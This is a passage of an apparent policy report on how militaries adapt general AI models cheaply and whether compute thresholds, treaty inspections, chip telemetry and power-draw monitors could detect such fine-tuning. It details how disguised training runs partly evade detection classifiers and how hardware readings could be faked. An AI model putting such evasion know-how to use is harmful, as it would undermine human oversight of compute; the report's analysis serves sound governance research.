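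Mythos is a general model, and the ability that helps a bank find holes in its own systems would also help an intruder find them. Anthropic made it a defensive tool by limiting access to a list of approved users, which it soon expanded by about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. The court order cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency, which both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, had started deploying Mythos. Even an outsider who knew everything about the model's training could not have told from it whether the agency was using Mythos to defend or attack.

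Anthropic has also used filters to give groups of users different levels of access. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security professionals advanced cyber abilities with fewer of these safeguards. A company can move a customer, including a government agency, from one group to the other in the time it takes to check the application.

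### Where this route breaks down

According to Hickey, the cost of converting a civilian technology includes research for the particular military use, connecting the model to military hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it compatible with existing systems. Scaffolding removes the cost of training but none of these costs.

Even simple integration is slow. Tucker reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for paperwork involving sensitive unclassified data began in February 2026. In June, an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but it went live on 31 August. A former defence official called the preparation "arduous". The Pentagon had to find chips, track each user's permissions, assemble the data that the model would draw on and anticipate what people would ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency built the environment while the National Security Agency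 looked for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use models on this platform for combat, and OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. A small offline model such as EdgeRunner 20B avoids that problem but is weaker.

Removing a model is also slow. The Pentagon planned to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August. According to Michael, about 90 percent of the work had moved by 10 September. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's report in early October, said that the Pentagon had stopped using them. iNews24 attributes the delay to the number of systems with Claude built in.

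Testing takes up part of this time. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. An armed force that wants the newest model must repeat these tests for every release, while companies and individuals can switch on the first day.

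The loop that makes scaffolding powerful also lets errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it will finish ten steps without a mistake 82 percent of the time and fifty steps only 36 percent of the time. Failing one time in five is a nuisance in a support assistant that handles complaints, but it could get people killed in a targeting assistant. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The company was arguing for its own contract terms, but the calculation above supports its claim for long tasks without human checks. Putting a person at the end of the loop, as in the naval example, catches some errors but gives up some of the speed.

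The remaining obstacle is the developer's terms. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and the court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, alter the deployed model or shut it down. The Pentagon's version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

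Anthropic's only real power was to refuse new terms, which it did when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress intended for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The district court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful, but Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026) reported a month later that an appeals court had left the ban standing. By then, most of the work was running on other companies' models.

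OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tried to keep some control by other means. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which covers classified work, states that the models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, and that OpenAI operates the safety filters itself. Engineers with security clearances stay involved, and the company rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. A developer that runs the filters can at least block a request, which Anthropic could not. Outsiders cannot check how well this works, and the contract bars autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. The restriction to the cloud is the stronger protection, because a drone cannot use the model without a connection.

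A company's usage limits also matter less when the customer has alternatives. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and that it now wanted several. The Pentagon has Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on one platform, so the next developer to refuse a use would probably delay less work than Anthropic did.

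## What compute thresholds record, and which modifications fall below them

Laws and treaty proposals on powerful AI models mostly set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP, and place extra duties on anyone who trains a model above it. The cheap conversions described so far use little or no training compute. Whether such rules would cover them depends on where the threshold is set and which compute counts towards it.

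### How a threshold regime works

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, explains why regulators chose compute. Developers can estimate it before a training run starts, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

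In general, a developer declares a run that exceeds the line, reports its size and tests the finished model for dangerous abilities. Depending on the results, the developer may have to add safeguards or, in the stricter proposals, stop. The contents of the report vary:

- The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have covered a company's current and planned training runs, the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and its safety measures.
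- The EU's AI Act requires developers above its line to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.
- According to Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier*, California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models every three months.
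- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask for the most in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty. Before a run begins, the developer would have to hand over all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

A regulator can learn from such reports who trained a large model, roughly how large it was and how it did on tests chosen in advance. The reports leave out most of what turns a model to military use, including who buys access later, what instructions, tools and databases they give it, and what other people do with downloaded weights. Where a law requires developers to state a model's intended uses, the statement covers only their plans at release.

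Some laws also deliberately exclude government use. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Developers may also redact their reports for national security if they describe and justify the redactions. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

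### Checking declared runs

A regulator that trusts domestic companies may accept their figures, but rival states would want proof. Shavit's 2023 scheme sets out in detail how to provide it.

1. **Register the chips.** Governments record the owner of every specialised AI chip, starting at the factory. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips efficiently in 2023.
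2. **Save snapshots.** At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy. The owner cannot swap in false weights beforehand because the timing is unpredictable.
3. **Keep a transcript.** For each training run, the owner stores the data in the order the model saw it, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights.
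4. **Match the two.** Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each hash. They retrain a few short stretches of the run to check that the transcript really leads to those weights. They do this on computers that both sides trust, so that the owner's data stays secret.
5. **Apply the rules.** Programs on the same computers check the transcript against whatever the parties have agreed, such as a limit on total compute.

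Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Nobody had found a provably secure way to detect forged transcripts, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult because one defence against forgery requires the owner to commit to the training data before the run starts, and much of that data does not exist until the model makes its attempts. This matters more now that developers spend so much of their compute on reinforcement learning.

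Inspectors must sample more chips to catch a smaller training run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. By Shavit's calculation, they would need to sample about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 24,000 a year to catch one the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The example fine-tuning run used eight chips for 44 hours and took 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Shavit's assumed rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, only one or two of the eight chips would have saved a snapshot. Inspectors who sampled 60 of the 100,000 chips in a year would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of picking a chip that had saved one, even if chips kept their records all year.

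If the parties did pick such a threshold, the scheme would work surprisingly well. An inspector cannot tell from one fragment whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the owner would have to produce a transcript for every sampled run. That transcript would include the fine-tuning data, which is the best evidence of purpose. But the inspectors would see only the answers to questions the parties had agreed to ask, not the data, and a rule about total compute would not include a question about military content.

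Fine-tuning also complicates one of Shavit's safeguards. An owner could disguise a long run as a chain of short ones, each starting where the last stopped, so Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated by a known method. Fine-tuning would need an exception because it starts from a finished model, and someone who had downloaded that model would have no transcript of its original training.

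Shavit deliberately left small training runs out of his scheme. He accepts that people can do serious harm by fine-tuning an existing model, but argues that enforcing rules at that scale would mean monitoring personal computers. His scheme allows inspectors to test a model by fine-tuning it themselves on a particular task, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a test would show which conversions take little compute, but not whether anyone had carried them out.

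### The lines in American and European law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward these thresholds. No known model had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold when they wrote.

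The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes all the compute the developer uses to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. About 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024.

Under a separate test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Apertus, a third would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5,000 times the compute in the worked example. Of the conversions in the previous sections, only Cursor's Composer 2.5 would clearly exceed that threshold, at nearly six times the original model's compute.

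California's frontier model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification. Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that developers' reporting duties apply when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

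New York's RAISE Act was slower than California's law to count fine-tuning toward its compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two laws and noted that California's count included fine-tuning, but did not say so of New York's. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* reports that Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 and that enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the new definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

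The amendment may also have removed distilled models from the law's coverage. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the December version covered models distilled from frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version follows California on which models are covered, and the definition of a frontier model that IRMI quotes is based only on compute.

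Both states therefore count later fine-tuning, but this makes little difference to a cheap conversion. If the original model is above 10²⁶ FLOP, every fine-tuned version is too, so you can't learn anything about the fine-tuning from the total. If the original is below that threshold, the fine-tuning matters only if it adds enough compute to cross it. The worked example would add 0.0004 percent of 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so even some leading models may start below the threshold.

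These laws also target large companies. California's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York now uses a revenue test too. A start-up or defence contractor that adapts an open model for an army would usually have too little revenue to meet these tests.

### Lines in treaty proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much lower thresholds. They want to prevent the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, which they fear could cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A monitored run could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors approved it in writing, and could use only techniques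 on an agreed list.

The draft defines a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training because of the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop anyone from modifying them heavily. Any further training of a model made before the agreement would count as post-training.

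The draft sets the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident and because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. It also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Smaller clusters could stay outside declared facilities, and runs below 10²² FLOP would not need to be reported.

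These limits would stop the conversions that use the most compute. By a rough estimate, Composer 2.5's additional training used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 160 times the post-training limit. The reinforcement learning example with million-token attempts, at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, is nine times the limit. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 probably took around 5 × 10²² FLOP, assuming its chips ran at a tenth of peak speed, so it would have needed approval. But the run that taught a 70-billion-weight model one skill through 100,000 short tasks took 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the monitoring line.

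A party to the treaty could do a lot of fine-tuning without telling anyone. For a 70-billion-weight model, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on about 24 billion tokens, more than half of what Olmo 3's developers used for its entire post-training. Scaffolding would be unaffected, because the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting.

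Other proposals cover post-training in less detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give compute thresholds for training, and the other four focus on verification methods and leave the thresholds open. Among the four with thresholds, the strictest limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in Scher and colleagues' draft, to 10²⁷. Only Scher and colleagues give a figure for post-training, though *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable.

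Miotti and colleagues' approach would in principle apply to both small and large modifications. But someone would have to decide whether a change had made the model more capable, and a model that has learned an army's terminology might not count as more capable. A regulator would also have to know about the modification.

### The worked example on this scale

The table compares the worked example's 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the main compute thresholds. It includes a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested in 2023 as the starting point for regulation. The suggestion appears in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals.

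| Line | FLOP | Times the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and the revoked US order | 10²⁶ | 240,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 24,000 |
| Scher and colleagues' ban on training | 10²⁴ | 2,400 |
| Scher and colleagues' ban on post-training, and the US order's line for biological data | 10²³ | 240 |
| Scher and colleagues' monitoring line | 10²² | 24 |
| Miotti and Wasil's 2023 proposal | 10²¹ | 2.4 |

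Park and colleagues' training on military documents falls below every threshold, although it was a fairly large job by the standards of military fine-tuning. Its first stage took about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/180 of even the 10²¹ FLOP threshold.

Lowering the thresholds further would not help much. Eight H100 chips running at a third of their peak speed would reach 10²¹ FLOP in a little over four days, so a regulator enforcing that threshold would have to track individual servers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can usually detect data centres with around 10,000 or more H100s, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A state that signed a treaty with a threshold that low would be relying on its rivals to declare their small runs honestly.

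### The criticism that thresholds miss targeting and intelligence

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker made the most direct criticism of thresholds from a military point of view in 2024. They argue that policymakers focused too much on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so neglected existing military uses in intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. Almost no model was trained with enough compute to cross the threshold in Biden's executive order, so its reporting rules effectively exempted these uses. Thresholds also do not apply to models built for one military task, or to the fine-tuning of commercial models on military data.

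Khlaaf and colleagues give examples of companies that were already selling such uses. Primer Technologies advertised software that would write targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI had pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite the Israeli army's Lavender and Gospel systems, which used personal data to help select targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models but see them as a precedent for relying on error-prone predictions about people.

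Khlaaf and colleagues are most worried about personal data, because companies train commercial models partly on information about private individuals, taken from the web or bought from data brokers. They argue that an adversary could use or extract this information to identify and track people, and that no reliable method exists to prevent it.

Khlaaf and colleagues propose separating military AI systems and personal data from commercial models. Developers would stop training commercial models on personal data, and limits on selling such data would also cover models trained on it. Armed forces would have to trace the data and human labour behind any model they used, and governments would study whether they could build military models without commercial ones. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that separate military models would still make mistakes and could leak their training data.

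Thresholds do miss these uses, as the table shows, but the claim that they "falsely correlate" compute with capability is too strong, because total compute is a fair, though imperfect, guide to what a model can do. Removing personal data would make it harder to use a commercial model against particular people, but would make little difference to the other conversions in this report. A model needs no personal data to learn army doctrine, summarise source code or find flaws in software.

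Separating military and commercial models could make a rival's intentions easier to see. An armed force that could not adapt a commercial model would have to pre-train its own, and a threshold might catch the large run needed for a strong model. Governments are unlikely to agree to this separation because their own militaries would also need to pre-train models. The Pentagon, for example, would have to replace the commercial models it uses with something more expensive and probably weaker. Even if a government imposed the rule on its own army, it could not stop a foreign one from downloading DeepSeek's weights.

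### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters reply that thresholds were meant to pick out the few models that deserve close testing, not to identify uses. Pistillo and colleagues call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an initial filter for models that may be risky. The tests then show what the selected models can do.

This is a reasonable defence of thresholds as a way to track capability, but it also implies that they do not track purpose. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds miss even some dangerous capabilities, such as those of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for poisons instead of avoiding them, it proposed tens of thousands within six hours.

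One response is to set lower thresholds for particular fields, as Biden's order did for biological data. A similar threshold for military data would have to be below 10²⁰ FLOP to catch most of the projects described earlier. The army and its contractors would be responsible for declaring those runs, although they have the most reason to keep them secret.

### Counting fine-tuning above 15 percent

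Pistillo and Villalobos propose a way to keep developers from using fine-tuning to avoid a threshold. Suppose a company has a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the reporting threshold in Biden's order. If it trained a better model from scratch, it would cross the threshold and have to report. If it instead continued training the old model on general data with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it might avoid reporting if the regulator did not add the two figures together.

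Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning compute toward a model's total once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They base the figure on a finding that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement in general performance, about 2 percent, once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute. In the example, the fine-tuning is 22 percent, so the regulator would count it and the model would cross the threshold. California and New York have since gone further, at least on paper, by counting later fine-tuning with no minimum.

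The 15 percent rule suits companies trying to build a generally better model, but it would not catch most military conversions, which aim to teach a narrow subject or skill. Pistillo and Villalobos show three families of models whose test scores rose after fine-tuning that took less than 10 percent of the original compute. The worked example used 0.007 percent of Apertus's pre-training compute. Even R1's reasoning training, which changed what the model could do far more than training on a set of army manuals would, took about 5.5 percent as many chip-hours as pre-training.

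Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to account for methods that save training compute, including distillation and using more compute when a model answers questions. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. To count this, a regulator would have to know how much compute each person uses to run a model after its release.

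## Detecting fine-tuning from power draw and chip telemetry

Small fine-tuning runs fall below every proposed threshold, so a regulator who wants to know about them needs evidence other than a developer's declared total. The chips might provide it, because they behave differently when training a model than when running one. In 2026, three research teams tested how reliably an outsider could tell the two apart.

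### Why training leaves a trace

Running a model, or inference, takes only a forward pass from input to answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and this difference can't be eliminated because the model needs the extra steps to learn.

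The weight update shows up as a brief dip in power draw, because the chip spends most of that stage moving numbers in and out of memory rather than calculating.

When many chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange gradients. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second, and the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls with it. Chips serving many users don't share a rhythm like this, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

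### The chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips continuously report readings on their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these once a second: power, temperature, memory use, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory are, and traffic to and from the chip. None of the readings reveals the model, the data or the training settings, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip down.

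The researchers made 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. The jobs included ordinary training, LoRA fine-tuning, chatbots, scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the runs, they tried to disguise training as something else. They then used the readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell training from other jobs.

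The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed about 1 percent of training and mistook 3 percent of other work for training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent on chip models that the researchers had left out of its training data.

The 98.2 percent figure includes disguises that the classifier had already seen in other runs. To test it on unfamiliar ones, Rahman and Tajdari withheld each of their 20 families of disguise in turn, and average accuracy fell to 92.2 percent. When training ran across several chips, the classifier still caught at least 99.6 percent of it, because the traffic between chips is an extra clue. It did worst when the person disguising the work had studied an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43 and 87 percent. The low figure was for LoRA on a single chip. Once the classifier had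 seen examples of a particular disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

These results are more useful for policing large training runs than for detecting fine-tuning, which often needs only a few chips. The error rate is also a bigger problem for small jobs. Suppose inspectors watch 100,000 chips, of which eight are secretly fine-tuning a model and the rest are serving customers. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, the classifier would flag about 3,000 chips that are serving customers, along with the eight. Inspectors could require stronger evidence before acting, but they would then miss more training. Or they could wait to see which flags persisted, which would clear the random errors, but a classifier often makes the same mistake repeatedly on the same kind of work.

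The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company monitoring a customer can trust them because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine, but a state that owns its data centre could report false readings to an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, a digital signature on the readings, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

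Those protections are years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by how close they are to use. Job classification can be used now if the operator cooperates. Secure meters inside the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to become widespread. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari ran such tests two months later, so the hardware is now the larger problem.

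### A probe on the power cable

An inspector who distrusts the chip's own readings can measure its electricity supply instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

Their experiment is the most direct evidence on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning was the only kind of training they recorded. They recorded 17 open-weight models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, each while answering questions and while going through LoRA, full fine-tuning and a common variant of it. They also recorded 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

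They then made 680 recordings of fine-tuning under four kinds of disguise. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth was disguised LoRA, which it caught 48 to 88 percent of the time, varying among the 17 models. LoRA is harder to detect because it changes few weights, which makes the update very short. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the power dip during the update, and detection rose to at least 98 percent. They set the rule so that it flagged none of their recordings of ordinary inference or non-AI work. Since they designed it after seeing where the classifier failed, a disguise that nobody has tried would be a harder test.

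The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make disguise uneconomic for the largest training runs, which is probably right, but the argument doesn't apply to a small fine-tuning job. With the slowest disguise, the worked example of fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take six days instead of 44 hours and cost about €2,300 instead of €700, a negligible increase for a defence ministry.

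The probe monitors only one chip, and someone has to fit it inside the server. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need people on site continuously. They have tested only one model of chip, although the built-in readings gave similar results across nine chips.

### A meter on the whole data centre

An inspector would find it much easier to put one meter on the cable that supplies a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw to work out what such a meter could detect, because companies keep measurements of this kind private. They based the training part on published measurements but had to devise the inference part themselves, and have not checked it against a real site.

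Their method looks for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency. It then searches for one slowly drifting rhythm that stands out in frame after frame. Engineers developed the technique for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

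When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. The best disguise the researchers tried hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught 87 percent of the runs that used it. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

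All of these results are for one large run that takes 90 percent of the computing power. The simulated site also had four fine-tuning runs, which shared 5 percent of the computing power, and four small training runs, which shared another 5 percent. These eight jobs ran whether or not the large run was present, and the researchers set the alarm level with them included, so the method treats fine-tuning as normal activity.

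The simulated fine-tuning runs are also large by military standards. Each takes 1.25 percent of the computing power, which at a 10-megawatt site is about 125 kilowatts, or roughly 125 chips, whereas the worked example needs eight. On a single chip, the training rhythm changes the power draw by only about 0.4 percent in the team's own measurements, because most of the swing comes from many chips pausing together.

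A site that did little except fine-tuning would be easier to spot, since fine-tuning has a slower rhythm than a large training run, with deeper swings. If an agreement allowed fine-tuning, though, that rhythm would trigger alarms at sites that were complying. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the method can't identify which job produced a rhythm or how large the job is. Some inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may also have a rhythm.

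### Finding the chips

An inspector can fit a sensor only at a site they know about and can enter. The main way to find data centres without the owner's help is to look for their cooling equipment in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building of its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 chips can use the sort of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

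The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. Its image classifier found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies with better images and other sources may do better. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

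Sales records can cover some of the gap. Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder can be traced too. They still expect about a million chips to be unaccounted for, enough to run the worked example 125,000 times at once.

### The 16-chip limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would close part of this gap by requiring any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Governments would look for existing chips using mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, and mechanisms built into the chips might later take over some of their work.

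This would solve much of the access problem, since a current probe is practical in a building where inspectors already work. But the limit has to be low enough to constrain fine-tuning, and 16 chips can do a lot of it. The table shows how long the earlier example conversions would take on a cluster just within the limit, using the chip-hours given there and treating the chips as roughly equal to H100s except where noted.

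| Conversion | Chip-hours | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 70 billion weights on 1 billion tokens | 352 | 22 hours |
| Park and colleagues' model of military doctrine | 166, on the faster B200 | About a day |
| One skill learned from 100,000 short tasks | 25,000 | 65 days |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training | 147,000 | Just over a year |
| Lowest worst-case budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss test | 500,000 | Three and a half years |

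The limit would make it impractical to give a model broad new reasoning skills in an unmonitored building, and would slow training in a single skill. It would do almost nothing to stop a team from teaching a model military knowledge. Lowering the limit to catch that work would mean monitoring individual servers, since eight H100s often come in a single machine. An even lower limit would reach the consumer graphics cards that can already run LoRA on a large model.

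### Training, but for what?

Even if inspectors had a trusted probe on every chip and no sites were hidden, they would know when each chip was training a model but not what the model was for. Artificialy's translation tool for Ticino and Park and colleagues' model of military doctrine each came from fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights. Both used the same forward pass, backward pass and weight update, and a power trace shows only those steps.

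Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that the monitor cannot read companies' data, because companies would object to one that could. But fine-tuning is such an ordinary commercial activity that military monitors would learn very little about a site by detecting training there, unless its operator had promised to do none.

### Checking data and code

An inspector has to examine what went into a run to learn its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states might do this without handing over their secrets. The owner of a data centre would declare each large job, with its model, data and code. Trusted computers would re-run samples of the job to check the declaration, as in Shavit's scheme. They could then test the data and code against an agreed rule and send out only a pass or a fail.

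Such a rule could address military use directly. Baker and colleagues give the example of limits on models specialised for military purposes, which states might define by their training data, such as weapons data. This comes closer than any sensor to identifying a model's purpose. But they add that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications", and they designed their system for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months.

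Inspectors would look for undeclared work by estimating how much computing a site had done and checking that the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it, so the system would miss smaller jobs. Power use is only a rough guide to computing, because chips can run at anything from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the job. Even if inspectors could account for 99 percent of the work at a site with 10,000 chips, the missing 1 percent would be equivalent to the work of 100 chips, enough to run the worked example twelve times at once.

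Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Staff know what a project is for, so their accounts are the only kind of evidence that can reveal its purpose without access to the data. This works best on large projects, where any of hundreds of people might talk. A project like TRACLM, whose paper had two authors, has far fewer people who could come forward or be interviewed.

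Getting states to agree to such a test is a harder problem. A state might let a rival's program test a commercial laboratory's training data and return a pass or fail result. It is much less likely to allow this for the classified data an army would most want to use to fine-tune a model.

### Chips that enforce rules

Another approach is to build the checking into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposed sealing a second processor in with the AI chip to monitor its work and enforce rules that governments could update. *Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how states might use such a system against military applications. One idea is for civilian chips to detect certain kinds of risky biological data and block training on them, so that this training could happen only in supervised facilities.

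This approach suits biology because genetic sequences are easy to distinguish from other data. Army manuals are ordinary prose, and a chip that blocked training on them would also need a rule for military history, news reports and novels. Satellite images are no easier to screen, since the same pictures can teach a model to count tanks or lorries. Aarne and Petrie themselves doubt that a chip could recognise military use, writing that it could hardly determine whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

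They also suggest that these chips could keep a model's weights on a group of approved machines, which would stop anyone from fine-tuning it elsewhere. That might work for a future model whose developer wanted it, but not for existing open-weight models.

Chip tampering is a bigger threat to detecting fine-tuning than to detecting large training runs. Aarne and Petrie note that someone would have to compromise a large number of chips to break rules on developing models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning. One safeguard they propose is taking apart one in every thousand finished chips for inspection, which they calculate would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. By the same formula, the chance of catching a batch of eight is 0.8 percent. Other safeguards would add to that, but each would have to work on very small numbers of compromised chips.

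Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing the roughly 4 million data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion, and the company has sold many more since.

### Why scaffolding escapes

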